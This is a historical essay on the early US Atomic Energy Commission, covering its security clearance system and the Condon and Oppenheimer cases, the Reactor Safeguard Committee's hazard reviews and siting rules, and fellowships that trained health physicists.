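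A chemist doing unclassified research for a contractor might therefore never need a full investigation, while a chemist the Commission hired to inspect the same research needed one before he started. The difference hardly mattered to weapons designers, who handled restricted data every day, but it meant that full-time oversight staff needed a full investigation even to start on unclassified work.

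The program could not shut down while the FBI investigated everyone on the payroll, so Congress let the Commission employ people from the Manhattan Project until their investigations were complete. Those whom the Army had given access to secret information could keep it during that time. After that, they needed clearance like everyone else. Friendships and political activities that Army officers had tolerated during the war could now count against them. The Commission cleared J. Robert Oppenheimer, the most prominent of these scientists, in 1947.

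Congress did not explain how to weigh a person's associations. The Commission had to decide, for example, whether a physicist was dangerous because a friend had belonged to the Communist Party ten years earlier. The Commission took two years to publish any criteria.

### One case through the system

A physicist working for the contractor at Oak Ridge in May 1948 would have filled in a personnel security questionnaire and given his fingerprints. If he used restricted data, the FBI would have made a full field investigation, interviewing people who knew him. For a construction worker at a secret plant, the check might go no further than the FBI's central files.

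The Commission's local manager cleared a physicist if the FBI's report contained nothing derogatory, and could also clear him if the derogatory information was minor. Serious cases, which the Commission called "substantially derogatory", received further review. A security officer might first talk to the physicist informally, in case there was a verifiable innocent explanation. If doubts remained, the Commission told him the reasons in as much detail as it thought it could, and sometimes suspended his access to secrets while the case went on.

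The physicist could answer in writing and appear before a local personnel security board, with a lawyer and witnesses. The board made a recommendation to the local manager, who made one to the general manager in Washington. If the local manager's recommendation was unfavorable, the physicist could appeal to the Personnel Security Review Board, five prominent citizens led by Owen Roberts, a retired Supreme Court justice. This board could also only advise the general manager, who made the final decision.

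The physicist could not question the FBI's confidential informants or learn who they were, so he might have to explain a conversation without knowing who had reported it.

Until September 1950, the Commission decided an applicant's case on the investigative report, without a hearing or appeal. A professor whom the Commission wanted for a new post therefore had less protection than a physicist who had stayed at Los Alamos since the war.

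| Date | Change in procedure |
|---|---|
| 1947 | The general manager replaced the Army's clearance program |
| May 1947 | The Commission first used an ad hoc board and informal interviews |
| July 1947 | The Commission created the review board that Roberts chaired |
| 15 April 1948 | Local managers gained the power to clear people, using nine interim criteria; people already in the program gained a right to a hearing |
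| September 1948 | The review board stopped work after its members resigned |
| 5 January 1949 | The Commission issued its criteria as a regulation |
| 10 March 1949 | The Commission announced a permanent review board |
| 19 September 1950 | Applicants gained a right to a hearing |
| April 1952 | Congress moved most contractor investigations from the FBI to the Civil Service Commission |

The procedure became fairer over the period, although for about six months from September 1948 a person who lost before a local board had no review board to appeal to. In some places, outsiders also joined the boards. From 1950 the Commission's Santa Fe office, which ran the weapons sites in New Mexico, had one panel of board members in New Mexico and another in California. The members came from science, law, education and business, and the office employed them as consultants. Scientists on these boards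 oversaw their colleagues' trustworthiness, which was not the work the Commission's recruiters had in mind when they said they needed more scientists.

Officials could treat information as derogatory even if it was not listed in the published criteria. In November 1954, a university scientist who had testified in one clearance case described others he knew of. Officials had held it against people that they had belonged to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, that a brother had learned Russian, or that the Soviet embassy had sent them a bulletin they hadn't asked for. He was a critic picking the worst cases, and he did not identify the agencies.

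Between December 1947 and 1952, the program's workforce grew by about 88,000 people, all of whom needed some kind of check, as did anyone hired to replace workers who left. Congress made the 1952 change because using the FBI for every case was slow and unnecessary. Disputed cases could take very long. The critic's friend waited two years for his clearance, and by then he no longer wanted the job.

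### Oak Ridge and the attack on Condon

The politics of the investigations worried scientists at least as much as the delay. *Edward Condon and the Cold War Politics of Loyalty* (Wang, 2001) describes how the House Committee on Un-American Activities began investigating scientists at Oak Ridge in June 1946, while the House was debating the atomic energy bill. J. Parnell Thomas, who became the committee's chairman after that year's elections, bitterly opposed civilian control. He wrote in a magazine that scientists were prone to joining organizations that were often Communist fronts.

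In 1947 and 1948 the Commission questioned the clearances of several Oak Ridge scientists. Those whose cases came up before April 1948 had no established right to a hearing, and their colleagues wondered who would be next. But these cases explain little about why people left Oak Ridge. Hewlett and Duncan report that some scientists there were talking of resigning early in 1948. They link this to the change of contractor, which had convinced many that the Commission knew little about managing research. Others were due to move to Argonne anyway.

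The most famous case was that of Edward Condon, a theoretical physicist who worked not for the Commission but as director of the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. He had been Oppenheimer's assistant director at Los Alamos in 1943, but he clashed with General Groves over security and living conditions and resigned after six weeks. After the war he helped draft the law that created the Commission. He needed clearance under that law because some of his work at the bureau concerned atomic energy.

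On 1 March 1948 Thomas's committee called Condon "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". It cited as evidence his foreign and left-wing acquaintances, his membership in a society for scientific exchange with the Soviet Union, and his pending clearance from the Commission. According to Wang, the clearance was pending only because the Commission had a backlog. The committee also quoted an FBI letter that linked Condon to an alleged spy, but left out the next sentence, in which the FBI wrote that there was no evidence that their contacts had anything to do with espionage.

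Condon had already passed a separate loyalty review, which the federal government required of all its employees. The Commission did not reach its decision until July. Physics Today's *Condon Cleared* (1948) reported that all five commissioners agreed, in a memorandum made public on July 15, that they had "no question whatever" about his loyalty. They had two FBI investigations to draw on. In September, President Truman greeted Condon on stage at a scientific meeting and denounced smears against scientists.

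About 150 scientists, including nine Nobel laureates, publicly supported Condon by endorsing a dinner in his honor. That autumn the Federation of American Scientists, which grew out of the atomic scientists' campaign for civilian control, formed a committee on loyalty problems. According to Physics Today's *Loyalty and Security*, a new committee later took over from it, so the federation evidently still considered loyalty a problem.

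Condon's own troubles lasted much longer. In April 1951 a congressman revived the charges, and the Commerce Department had to reassess his loyalty under revised rules. Condon left the government that August for a well-paid job at Corning Glass Works. The House committee finally questioned him in September 1952, for six hours, and found nothing new.

### A Communist fellow and the Hickenlooper inquiry

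In the spring of 1949 it came out that Hans Freistadt, a physics student at the University of North Carolina who held one of the Commission's fellowships, was a member of the Communist Party. The Commission had not investigated him. He was neither an employee nor a user of restricted data, so section 10 did not require an investigation.

The Joint Committee took up the matter in May. Oppenheimer's letter to its chairman, published as *A Letter to Senator McMahon*, became part of the hearings on the 17th. Oppenheimer thought that the question of investigating fellows had implications for federal support beyond the Commission's own program. Congress nevertheless added a condition to the Commission's appropriation that year requiring an FBI investigation of every fellow from then on. The rule affected people who were still training and had not yet chosen between building and oversight.

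As Oppenheimer had predicted, the idea of requiring clearance spread. In 1950 the House passed a bill for a National Science Foundation with amendments that would have required FBI clearance for all the foundation's employees and scholars, and for foreigners associated with it. The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the Senate's bill had no comparable provision, and scientists protested strongly. The final law instead required fellows to take an oath and sign an affidavit.

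Senator Bourke Hickenlooper accused the Commission of mismanagement a few days after the fellowship hearing. Clearance was an important part of the Joint Committee's inquiry that summer. Committee members objected particularly to emergency clearances, which the Commission had used to let some people start work before the FBI had fully investigated them. According to later reports, the Commission had to revoke only an extremely small percentage of these clearances.

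Emergency clearance was almost the only quick way to bring in a scientist who had another offer. After the inquiry, a manager who used it had to consider how to defend the decision to Congress if the FBI later found a problem. This probably slowed recruiting for both kinds of job, though it is hard to know by how much.

### Did clearance keep scientists away?

On 26 March 1948, members of the National Academy of Sciences gave one of the clearest warnings that attacks like the one on Condon "may deter willing scientists from entering Government employ" (World History Commons, *National Academy of Sciences objects to political persecution of Condon, 1948*). Government departments asked the Academy to recommend and help recruit scientists for important posts, so its members were well placed to notice refusals. But they were writing less than four weeks after the attack on Condon, and they warned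 only of a possible effect and named nobody who had refused. They also promised that American scientists would always be willing to help the government, and in an emergency would do so whatever the personal sacrifice.

The Atomic Scientists of Chicago, a group of people who had worked on the bomb, commissioned the National Opinion Research Center to survey scientists' feelings about government service. Time took the survey as some evidence of how ordinary scientists felt, and thought that the Condon affair had helped scare valuable people away. The group had campaigned on these questions, though an outside organization did the polling. The larger problem is that scientists who told an interviewer that government jobs looked unattractive had not necessarily been offered one.

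Walter Gellhorn, a law professor at Columbia, spent two years studying the subject and interviewed scientists, administrators, defense officials and educators for *Security, Loyalty, and Science* (1950). One of his questions was whether "fear of the smear" discouraged scientists from public service. Such interviews are good for learning how the system worked and what people resented about it, but less useful for estimating how many people it kept away, because those who never applied are hard to find.

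Condon, the obvious example, left the government in 1951. Wang thinks he did so partly because he was frustrated at the prospect of another political fight and partly because Corning's offer attracted him. He later applied for clearance to work on a Navy project at Corning and received it in June 1954, but the Secretary of the Navy revoked it in October. Condon was at first ready to fight, but in December he gave up, saying that he was unwilling to go through "a potentially indefinite series of reviews and re-reviews". This was a clear refusal with a stated reason, but it concerned work for a military contractor, not an oversight role. Condon was also reacting to years of being investigated himself, whereas the Academy's members had worried that scientists with no such history would read about him and stay away.

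A critic writing in November 1954 said there was no doubt that some very able scientists had refused to advise the Commission. He said they expected to pass the investigation but thought it absurd to require one in their fields. The Commission could not take on even a consultant in general genetics without full clearance, though the work involved no secrets.

He gave no names, so nobody can check this, but I find it more convincing than the general warnings because he described who refused and why.

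The fields he described also mattered for safety. The Commission was already short of people who understood what radiation did to the body, and a geneticist with no interest in weapons had little reason to put up with an investigation for a few days of advising.

Clearance may have discouraged part-time advisers more than full-time laboratory scientists, though both needed it. An adviser whom the Commission wanted for two or three weeks a year went through the same investigation as a physicist moving to Los Alamos for several years. The adviser already had a job and would lose almost nothing by refusing.

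Physicists also had reasons unrelated to clearance to stay away, as the poor response to the hydrogen bomb project showed. The explanation in *Prof. Kirtley F. Mather, February 19, 1950* (1950) is that men with grave reservations about the atomic bomb had worked on it only because they feared Germany would build one first, and did not feel the same pressure from the Soviet Union.

Defenders of the system had a serious argument in the case of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos with the British team and who confessed in January 1950 to giving atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. His confession made it hard to argue that scientists' word was good enough. Even the critic of 1954 conceded that tighter security might have prevented the wartime leaks, though he thought it would have slowed the work badly. Commission officials could also point out that they had cleared Condon and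 given people more chances to answer charges.

Recruiting continued. Lawrence Hafstad took over reactor development in January 1949, less than a year after the attack on Condon. Henry Smyth became a commissioner during the fellowship dispute. Well-known scientists, including Willard Libby, John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner, continued to join the General Advisory Committee (GAC).

But these appointments don't show that the investigations did no harm. Von Neumann, who called himself violently anti-communist, had less to fear from questions about his associations than a man with Condon's politics did. The investigations may have changed which scientists served more than how many, and that would be hard to see from a list of filled posts.

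### The Oppenheimer hearing

By the end of 1953 Oppenheimer had left the GAC but was still a consultant to the Commission. On 23 December the Commission told him that it had suspended his clearance and gave him a list of allegations, according to the majority opinion of the Atomic Energy Commission (1954). He asked for a hearing.

Formally, Oppenheimer had all the protections that the Commission had added since 1947. In March it told him who would sit on his personnel security board, and he had the right to challenge the members but did not. The chairman was Gordon Gray, president of the University of North Carolina. The others were Thomas Morgan, a businessman, and Ward Evans, a chemist. Oppenheimer's lawyers had raised the question of their own clearance as early as 18 January, according to the Atomic Energy Commission, but his lead lawyer went through the hearing without it. The Commission's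 lawyer had clearance and could read the FBI's files.

The hearing began on 12 April 1954 and lasted into May. On 14 April, staff at Oppenheimer's former laboratory received a bulletin about it that Los Alamos National Laboratory's *J. Robert Oppenheimer* describes as mostly procedural, with few specifics.

Gray and Morgan found Oppenheimer loyal but recommended against restoring his clearance, and Evans dissented. The majority put a good deal of weight on Oppenheimer's lack of enthusiasm for the hydrogen bomb. They were unhappy with the choice they faced. In a passage quoted in Time's *The Atom*, they wrote that "mature practical judgment" might have led them to recommend simply not using him as a consultant, which would have made a decision on clearance unnecessary, but they thought the Commission's rules did not let them do this.

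Oppenheimer skipped the appeal to the review board and asked the commissioners to decide. On 29 June, the day before his consultancy was due to end, they announced that they had voted four to one against him. Physics Today's *Decision* (1954) lists Lewis Strauss, Thomas Murray, Eugene Zuckert and Joseph Campbell in the majority and Smyth as the dissenter. The majority opinion rested on Oppenheimer's character and associations, many of which the Commission had known about for years. Its signers said they had attached no importance to his views on the hydrogen bomb.

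Smyth (1954) dissented in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*. He accepted the Gray board's finding that Oppenheimer was completely loyal and said that Oppenheimer was not a security risk. Smyth thought the Commission had to ask whether employing Oppenheimer in the future would be in the interests of the American people. Smyth was the only scientist on the Commission and Evans was the only scientist on the Gray board, and both voted to restore Oppenheimer's clearance.

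For prospective advisers, the Gray board's reasoning was probably more worrying than the old stories about left-wing friends. A weapons designer could usually do his job without saying whether the weapon ought to exist, but the GAC's members had to address that question when the Commission asked. Two of the board's three men had now treated Oppenheimer's attitude toward the hydrogen bomb as a security matter. The commissioners said they had ignored his views, but this may not have reassured many people, since he lost his clearance anyway. An adviser could conclude that it was safer to serve and say less, a change that would not appear in attendance records.

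In June the Commission also published the 992-page transcript, although Gray had told witnesses that their testimony would stay confidential. The Federation of American Scientists reported that three members of the Joint Committee criticized the decision. Colleagues could now read what scientists had said frankly about them.

The critic of November 1954 thought the harm to government laboratories would probably never be fully known. He asked how many scientists would now choose to work elsewhere but did not estimate the number.

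In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision because the Commission had used a flawed process that violated its own regulations.

The best-placed advisers stayed after the Oppenheimer decision in 1954. I. I. Rabi, who had testified for Oppenheimer, chaired the GAC until 1956. Smyth resigned in September 1954, but von Neumann, who had also testified for Oppenheimer, and Libby both became commissioners within a year of the decision.

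## The Reactor Safeguard Committee, 1947 to 1953

In June 1947 the Commission set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee, a panel of scientists, to study how its reactors might fail. The committee met part-time under the physicist Edward Teller and assessed the hazards of reactors that the laboratories and contractors wanted to build. Its members had no part in planning production, but the Commission they advised owned the reactors.

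### Why the Commission wanted outsiders

The NRC's *ACRS History*, a page about the panel's modern successor, gives the official explanation, which mentions only a concern for reactor safety. There may also have been more specific reasons. Few people in Washington could have checked a reactor design in 1947, and many of those who could worked for the laboratories that produced the designs. An administrator was also badly placed to argue about physics with someone like Eugene Wigner, whose uranium experiment at Oak Ridge had caused a dispute that March. A panel of scientists might have settled it, but that the commissioners had this dispute in mind is only a guess.

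The committee sent its recommendations to the general manager, Carroll Wilson. Mazuzan and Walker describe the committee's founding but don't say who asked Teller to be chairman.

The committee's report of 10 February 1948 on a proposed reactor names five members. It survives as an appendix to the *Supplementary Report to Reactor Safeguard Committee*, which Stuart McLain later signed for the group in charge of that reactor. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Aircraft Reactor Experiment Hazards Summary Report* (1952) lists the people who received copies. Three of the five members named in 1948 are on that list, so the outside scientists on it were probably the committee, but the list has no label and also includes Commission staff.

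| Name | Field | Employer | Listed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Teller, chairman | Physics | University of Chicago, later Los Alamos | 1948 and 1952 |
| Manson Benedict | Chemical engineering | Atomic Energy Commission by 1952 | 1948 and 1952 |
| Abel Wolman | Sanitary engineering | Johns Hopkins University | 1948 and 1952 |
| Joseph Kennedy | Chemistry | Washington University in St. Louis | 1948 |
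| Benjamin Holzman | Meteorology | U.S. Air Force | 1948 |
| Hymer Friedell | Radiology | Western Reserve University | 1952 |
| I. B. Johns | Chemistry | Monsanto | 1952 |
| Mark Mills | Physics | Princeton University | 1952 |
| Frederick Seitz | Physics | University of Illinois | 1952 |
| Harry Wexler | Meteorology | U.S. Weather Bureau | 1952 |

Teller served as chairman for all six years. The dates on which the others joined and left are uncertain, though Benedict and Wolman appear to have served for at least four years. (Some members' employers held Commission contracts, which raises a separate question about their independence.)

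The committee needed this odd mixture of people because a reactor accident would soon involve more than physics. A physicist could judge whether the chain reaction might run out of control. A chemist would have a better idea of which radioactive substances would escape as gases if it did, or if the fuel melted. A meteorologist could estimate where the wind would carry them, and a sanitary engineer knew what would happen if they got into a river that supplied towns downstream. Holzman wrote the supplement on climate for the February 1948 report. By 1952 the committee probably also had a radiologist, who would know what the radiation would do to people.

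### Trials on paper

Teller thought that reactor builders could not learn from their mistakes as other industries had. As Mazuzan and Walker relate, he reasoned that a mistake in making a car might kill between one and ten people, and a mistake in an airplane's safety devices might kill 150, but a mistake that released a reactor's radioactive contents in the wrong place could endanger a whole city. He therefore said that "the trials had to be on paper".

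The first engineer on the committee disagreed, telling Teller that safeguards should be based on experience rather than theory, and that nobody could establish any yet because the government's reactors were so new. He resigned after the first meeting, citing the pressure of other duties. This is a rare record of someone leaving an oversight post after objecting to how it worked, but the account is Teller's, and the engineer gave an ordinary reason for leaving.

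The engineer had a point, because people may not think of a kind of failure they have never seen. But if he was right, the Commission had to choose between building no new reactors and building them without safeguards, and it wasn't going to stop building. Teller's argument is strongest for a large reactor near a city and weaker for small reactors and parts of large ones, which engineers could test, and even break, without endangering many people. The reviews came to use experiments as well as theory. McLain's group had a full mock-up of its reactor and recommended using it to find out what large, fast changes in the chain reaction would do.

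After the committee had merged with another panel, Teller defended the paper method again in *The Safety of Nuclear Reactors*, written with McCullough and Mills. They wrote that too few reactor accidents had happened to provide useful statistics of the kind insurance companies have for cars. Nobody had yet died in a runaway reactor, which they attributed to exceptional luck that they did not expect to last. They also admitted that no reactor was foolproof, since "any system can be defeated by a great enough fool".

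They gave figures for a reactor producing 250,000 kilowatts of heat. A day after shutdown it would still contain about 300 million curies of radioactivity, as much as 300 tons of radium. The fission products from a year's operation could raise the radioactivity in a layer of air one kilometer deep and a thousand kilometers on each side to the highest level then considered tolerable. In a real accident only part of this material would escape, and it would spread unevenly, so the comparison illustrates the amount of radioactive material in the reactor and doesn't predict the contamination from an accident. That amount explains why the committee worried more about the release of radioactive material than about the force of an explosion.

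### What a review involved

The committee asked a reactor's designers to imagine the worst possible accident and to design equipment that would make it impossible. The members then tried to think of something worse. If they found a plausible accident that the designers had missed, they considered the analysis inadequate. Teller called this a "simple procedure". This worst-case accident soon became known as the "maximum credible accident", according to NRC's *Ensuring Safety in the First Temple of the Atom*.

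The procedure depended on what the members found plausible, and they had no formula for deciding this. A cautious panel could always assume one more failure, so the members had to judge when to stop adding them.

By 1951 the Commission had standardized the procedure in a document called the hazards summary report, which in most cases it wanted before deciding whether to build a reactor. The designers had to describe the reactor, its operating plan, its safety mechanisms and the disposal of its waste. They also had to estimate how much radioactive material a failure would release and the damage that would follow. They reported on the site's drainage, earthquakes and weather, the number of people living nearby, and any important factories and defense installations within range.

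The 1952 aircraft reactor report shows how much work this took. It ran to 116 pages, although the reactor was a small experiment with a maximum power of 3,000 kilowatts. It covered leaks, frozen fuel, sabotage, bombing, fire and flood, and its last section was called "The Ultimate Catastrophe". Oak Ridge National Laboratory prepared it with help from the Weather Bureau, the Public Health Service, the Geological Survey and a geologist at the University of Tennessee.

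Commission staff read each report first and passed it to the committee with their comments. If neither the report nor the comments contained anything unusual, the members could reach a judgment without meeting. For a new type of reactor or a serious problem, they called in the staff and the contractor's representatives.

The committee then advised the general manager. Mazuzan and Walker write that the commissioners valued its frankness but were careful about what they asked. Teller's committee could warn them that a reactor would endanger Chicago, but they did not want its opinion on how to balance safety against the rest of the program. They believed the law left that decision to them.

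Many of these reports, including the one on the aircraft reactor, were secret, so people who lived near a site could not read about the risks to them. The reviewers were almost the only people outside the project who could object on their behalf. McCullough and colleagues wrote that people who worked at a reactor had knowingly accepted its hazards but its neighbors had not, and they called protecting the neighbors "a mandatory moral obligation".

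### The reactor meant for Chicago

At the end of 1947, the Commission decided to concentrate reactor development at the Argonne laboratory, which was building a new site in DuPage County, southwest of Chicago. Hewlett and Duncan describe Argonne as ideally located near a major city. Within weeks of that decision, however, the committee was treating Chicago's proximity as a reason not to put a powerful reactor there.

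The reactor was the High Flux Pile, which Oak Ridge scientists had partly designed in 1946 and 1947. It would run at 30,000 kilowatts and produce a very intense supply of neutrons for research and materials testing. The committee met at Oak Ridge on 8 and 9 February 1948 to consider moving it to DuPage County. The designers explained the reactor in person, and Walter Zinn, Argonne's director, gave advice. Wigner attended as the committee's consultant, though he had been codirector of the Oak Ridge laboratory during much of the design work. It must have been hard in 1948 to find a consultant who understood this kind of reactor and had no connection with the project.

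The members' report, which McLain's group reprinted in the *Supplementary Report to Reactor Safeguard Committee*, separates the hazards of normal operation from those of accidents. The members were not worried about a violent nuclear explosion. They estimated that such an explosion could not release as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, and without water in the reactor the chain reaction could not continue.

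The members were much more worried about losing the water. Fission products keep giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, and if a pipe broke below the level of the fuel, the tank might drain and the fuel melt. An hour after shutdown the reactor would still hold about 35 million curies, of which about 9 million might be gas and could escape into the air. The members also worried about the chemical plant that would process the used fuel, because a leak there could reach the surface water. They guessed that such a leak might endanger cities 50 miles away or more.

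The members praised the careful design and thought that proper design and operation could make a dangerous release very unlikely, but they weren't convinced that DuPage County was a suitable site. An accident there, "no matter how improbable", would threaten the whole Chicago area, and the prevailing winds increased the danger. This standard was stricter than asking the designers to prevent every plausible accident. The committee in effect assumed that its own paper method might fail, so it wanted distance as well.

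The designers replied with calculations. In June J. R. Huffman of Oak Ridge worked out that ten seconds after shutdown, the water in the tank would circulate by itself well enough to cool the fuel. He also listed other sources of water, including the fire department's ordinary trucks, and concluded that a failure of the cooling system would not melt the reactor. But his calculation of natural circulation assumed that the tank still held water, and the committee had also feared that it might be empty.

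Huffman and a colleague, S. Untermyer, brought a longer report with experimental results to the committee's meeting in Washington on 9 September. The members did not act on its recommendations because they had already decided that a 30,000-kilowatt reactor in DuPage County would be unsafe. The designers might understandably have found this exasperating, because they had answered an objection about cooling and then learned that a better answer would not have changed the decision about the site.

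Later in 1948 the Commission decided to open a remote reactor testing station, and it eventually chose a site near Arco, Idaho. The committee's advice very probably contributed to this decision, though McLain's group did not claim that it was the cause. The reactor went to Idaho under a new name, the Materials Testing Reactor.

The committee also seems to have affected the design. In the Idaho version, the pipes carrying water out of the tank rose above the fuel before leaving the building, so that a break outside could not drain the tank. The committee had described almost exactly that accident. McLain's group now put the danger to the surrounding population at an "extremely minute probability" and recommended building the reactor as designed. By then the contractor had already started construction, in May 1950. The committee influenced the reactor's location far more than the decision to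 build it.

### How far away was far enough

The committee put its views on distance into a formula in its summary report of 1950, which the Commission numbered WASH-3. If *P* is the reactor's power in kilowatts of heat, the distance *R* in miles was

R = 0.01 × √P

The reactor's owner was supposed to keep the public from living within that distance. The square root makes sense if the danger rises in proportion to the power and falls with the square of the distance, because *P* divided by *R*² is then the same for every reactor. The square root also makes the area of land proportional to the power, so an owner needed about a fifth of an acre for each kilowatt of heat.

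| Reactor | Heat (kilowatts) | Distance (miles) | Area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small research reactor | 10 | 0.03 | 0.003 (about 2 acres) |
| Aircraft reactor experiment | 3,000 | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| Materials Testing Reactor | 30,000 | 1.7 | 9 |
| Moderate power station | 250,000 | 5 | 79 |
| Large power station | 1,000,000 | 10 | 314 |

The rule was no trouble for the aircraft reactor, because the Commission owned all the land within 1.9 miles of it, but it was close to prohibitive for electric power. A reactor producing 250,000 kilowatts of heat would generate about 60,000 kilowatts of electricity, and its owner would have to control 79 square miles of land. McCullough and colleagues conceded that remote sites were often an unsatisfactory solution, because power stations had to be reasonably close to their customers.

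Builders also had reason to dislike the rule because its only variable was power. A company that spent money on a more stable reactor or a stronger building would have to leave as much empty land around it as a careless company with a reactor of the same power. The committee had itself suggested in 1948 that designers consider ways of confining the gases from a melted reactor. A building that could be relied on to hold them would have made a large exclusion area much less important, but the formula would still have required the same area.

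The formula also left out wind and groundwater. The committee had based much of its objection to DuPage County on such local conditions, so the formula could not replace the committee's judgment of particular sites.

### A reactor on a campus

North Carolina State College wanted to put a small reactor in the middle of its busy campus. It would be the first civilian reactor, and the Commission was eager to promote it. Unlike the committee's usual applicants, the college did not work for the Commission.

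According to NRC historian Thomas Wellock, the committee asked the college for a hazards report covering runaway reactions, fire, sabotage, earthquakes and everyday leaks. The college chose a water boiler, a type of reactor whose chain reaction weakens strongly as the temperature rises. People considered it "student-proof". The designers added interlocks and very dense concrete shielding to discourage sabotage.

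Teller and his colleagues liked this kind of safety best because it did not depend on anyone operating the controls correctly. In a later paper, McCullough and colleagues wrote that an ordinary reactor, whose power depended on its control system, could be upset "by a mere gremlin".

The college needed approval before it could commit its money, but its design was incomplete, so the Commission approved the project in two steps. Once the college had dealt with the most important safety questions, it could start building, and the Commission agreed by contract to supply enriched uranium. The Commission delivered the fuel only after the college had answered the remaining questions and the reactor had passed a final inspection. The reactor started up in September 1953. The Commission could enforce the committee's advice without a licensing system by withholding the uranium.

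### Why Teller took the job

Teller said that the committee was "about as popular—and also as necessary—as a traffic cop", according to Mazuzan and Walker. Friends impatient for progress called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention, and others teased him about working for the Commission's "Brake Department".

Teller made these good-humored remarks years later, when he could present himself as the man who had been right to be careful. They are better evidence of grumbling among builders than of a serious grudge. Enrico Fermi's 1948 complaint about caution and regulations in reactor work also suggests grumbling, as does the Huffman episode, although McLain's group described it without any sign of resentment.

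Teller was eager to build the hydrogen bomb, yet he spent six years slowing down reactor projects. The recollections that Mazuzan and Walker quote describe the committee's work but do not explain why he joined it. However, he had already left Los Alamos for Chicago by June 1947, so he did not have to turn down the weapons job he wanted in order to chair a safety committee.

Teller also did not have to give up much time. The committee met only 20 times in six years. If most meetings lasted two days, like the one at Oak Ridge, they took about a week a year, plus the reading. While he was chairman, Teller recruited for the hydrogen bomb project and helped start the Livermore laboratory. A full-time safety post would have made most of this impossible.

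The committee reviewed reactors rather than bombs, so he was mostly restraining other people's projects. He may also have enjoyed the work, since finding a possible accident that a laboratory's best designers had overlooked is a good puzzle for a theoretical physicist.

Teller did not see himself as an opponent of reactors, either. He and his coauthors wrote that members of the later committee were "exceedingly anxious to see rapid and fruitful development" of the technology. They presumably expected that a disaster near a city would set back that development as well as kill people. The committee's conduct fits the claim, though people who write about safety often feel obliged to say that they favor progress. It judged the site for the High Flux Pile dangerous but did not try to stop the reactor itself.

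### The location panel and the merger of 1953

In the fall of 1950 the Commission created another part-time group, the Industrial Committee on Reactor Location Problems. Rogers McCullough of Monsanto chaired it, and its members came from industry as well as science. They were to weigh the technical hazards that Teller's committee identified against other considerations in choosing a site. They looked at surrounding population density, earthquakes, and water, as well as property values.

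The Commission had been unwilling to ask Teller's committee how to balance safety against the Commission's program. It now asked a panel that included industrialists to do something similar for reactor sites, though it still made the decisions itself. There was a reasonable case for including them, since physicists had no special knowledge of land prices or how companies chose factory sites, and the exclusion rule had made land one of the main expenses of reactor safety. The risk was that the industrialists would give cost too much weight. Their appointment at least shows that the Commission thought safety reviews needed people from outside the universities.

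The two jobs were hard to separate in practice. Whether a site was too close to a town depended on how much radioactivity might escape, which was Teller's question, and on how many people lived there, which was partly McCullough's. In July 1953 the Commission merged the panels into the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. McCullough became its chairman, and Teller no longer led the reviewers.

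The merged committee was still only advisory. But Oak Ridge National Laboratory stated in a later hazards report that the committee had to approve such a report before a new reactor could run, so the laboratory's staff evidently regarded the committee's advice as binding.

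## Fellowships that trained a radiation safety workforce

The Reactor Safeguard Committee could do its work in about a week a year. But once a reactor was running, a health physicist had to measure the radiation around it every day and warn the crew when a job was becoming dangerous. This was a reviewing kind of oversight role, although almost everyone who did it in the Commission's early years worked inside an organization that made plutonium, weapons or reactors.

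### A new occupation

Health physics began as an occupation at the University of Chicago in 1942. A group of physicists began to assemble there to deal with radiation hazards shortly before the first reactor started up that December, according to *Graduate Programs for the Health Physicist in the United States*. People had until then measured radioactive material in milligrams, but they would now have to live with the equivalent of tons of radium. The group's members became known as health physicists because they were concerned with workers' health, as Pollard, Andrews and colleagues explain in *ORAU* (1980).

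By 1944 the Manhattan Project needed health physicists for the reactors at Hanford. To train them, the Health Physics Division at Oak Ridge set up a formal course that ran until 1950. Karl Morgan, who had studied cosmic rays before the war, headed that division for nearly thirty years and was still supervising trainees there in 1971.

In 1947 most people who knew radiation safety had learned it at one of the project's own sites, so the Commission could not simply hire more of them from universities. Production managers also wanted them, because better knowledge of the hazards would protect workers and might also cut costs. The Commission explained that year that it had to leave wide margins of safety in every operation because nobody knew exactly how harmful plutonium and fission products were.

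A senior health physicist of the 1950s was a college graduate in science, often with some postgraduate training. According to the Atomic Energy Commission (1957), he worked out principles of protection, devised instruments, helped educate workers and advised health authorities. Monitors did more of the routine measuring. At Oak Ridge, one monitor used a meter on a long pole to look for radioactivity in a plant, and another checked the face of the reactor before workers attached a lead shield to it.

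### Shields Warren's division

In 1947 the Commission asked a Medical Board of Review, seven senior scientists and administrators under Robert Loeb of Columbia University, for advice on its health program. The board urged the Commission to rapidly increase the number of physicians and health physicists, and to fund both the trainees and the universities that trained them. It also wanted the field to offer "definite careers". The board was proposing to train people who would spend their working lives on radiation protection, unlike Fermi and Teller, whose careers in physics did not depend on advising the Commission.

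The Commission appointed Shields Warren, a pathologist, as its first director of biology and medicine that October, nine months after James Fisk accepted the research directorship. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, Warren's division and its new advisory committee had less prestige than their counterparts in the physical sciences.

During the war the life sciences had mostly served industrial health. Warren wanted his division to expand beyond this service role, which included health physics, but he struggled to persuade the Commission to pay for basic research in biology as well. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Quarterly Progress Report* (1950) still lists training health physicists among five subjects on which the biology and medicine program would concentrate in the coming year. The Commission then counted about 375 professional health physicists in the field, including some at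 clinics and experimental stations, and expected to need more as production and isotope use grew.

Warren's division could sponsor training and recommend limits on radiation exposure, but the contractors ran radiation protection at the plants. The Commission's field offices supervised them.

### How the fellowships worked

In 1948 the Commission began paying for graduate fellowships across the sciences and supported the health physics trainees at Oak Ridge as a special group. The National Research Council ran the program until it stopped appointing new fellows because of the 1949 loyalty rule. The Oak Ridge Institute of Nuclear Studies, a group of southern universities that later became Oak Ridge Associated Universities, took over the health physics fellowships, beginning with the class that started in fall 1950.

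The institute paired universities with laboratories. Fellows at Vanderbilt University in Nashville took courses for an academic year and then spent three months at Oak Ridge. Those at the University of Rochester, which was already training fellows, went to Brookhaven. Vanderbilt taught mainly physical science and health physics, with some biology, while Rochester put biology first. The courses carried graduate credit, and some fellows received extensions to finish a master's degree.

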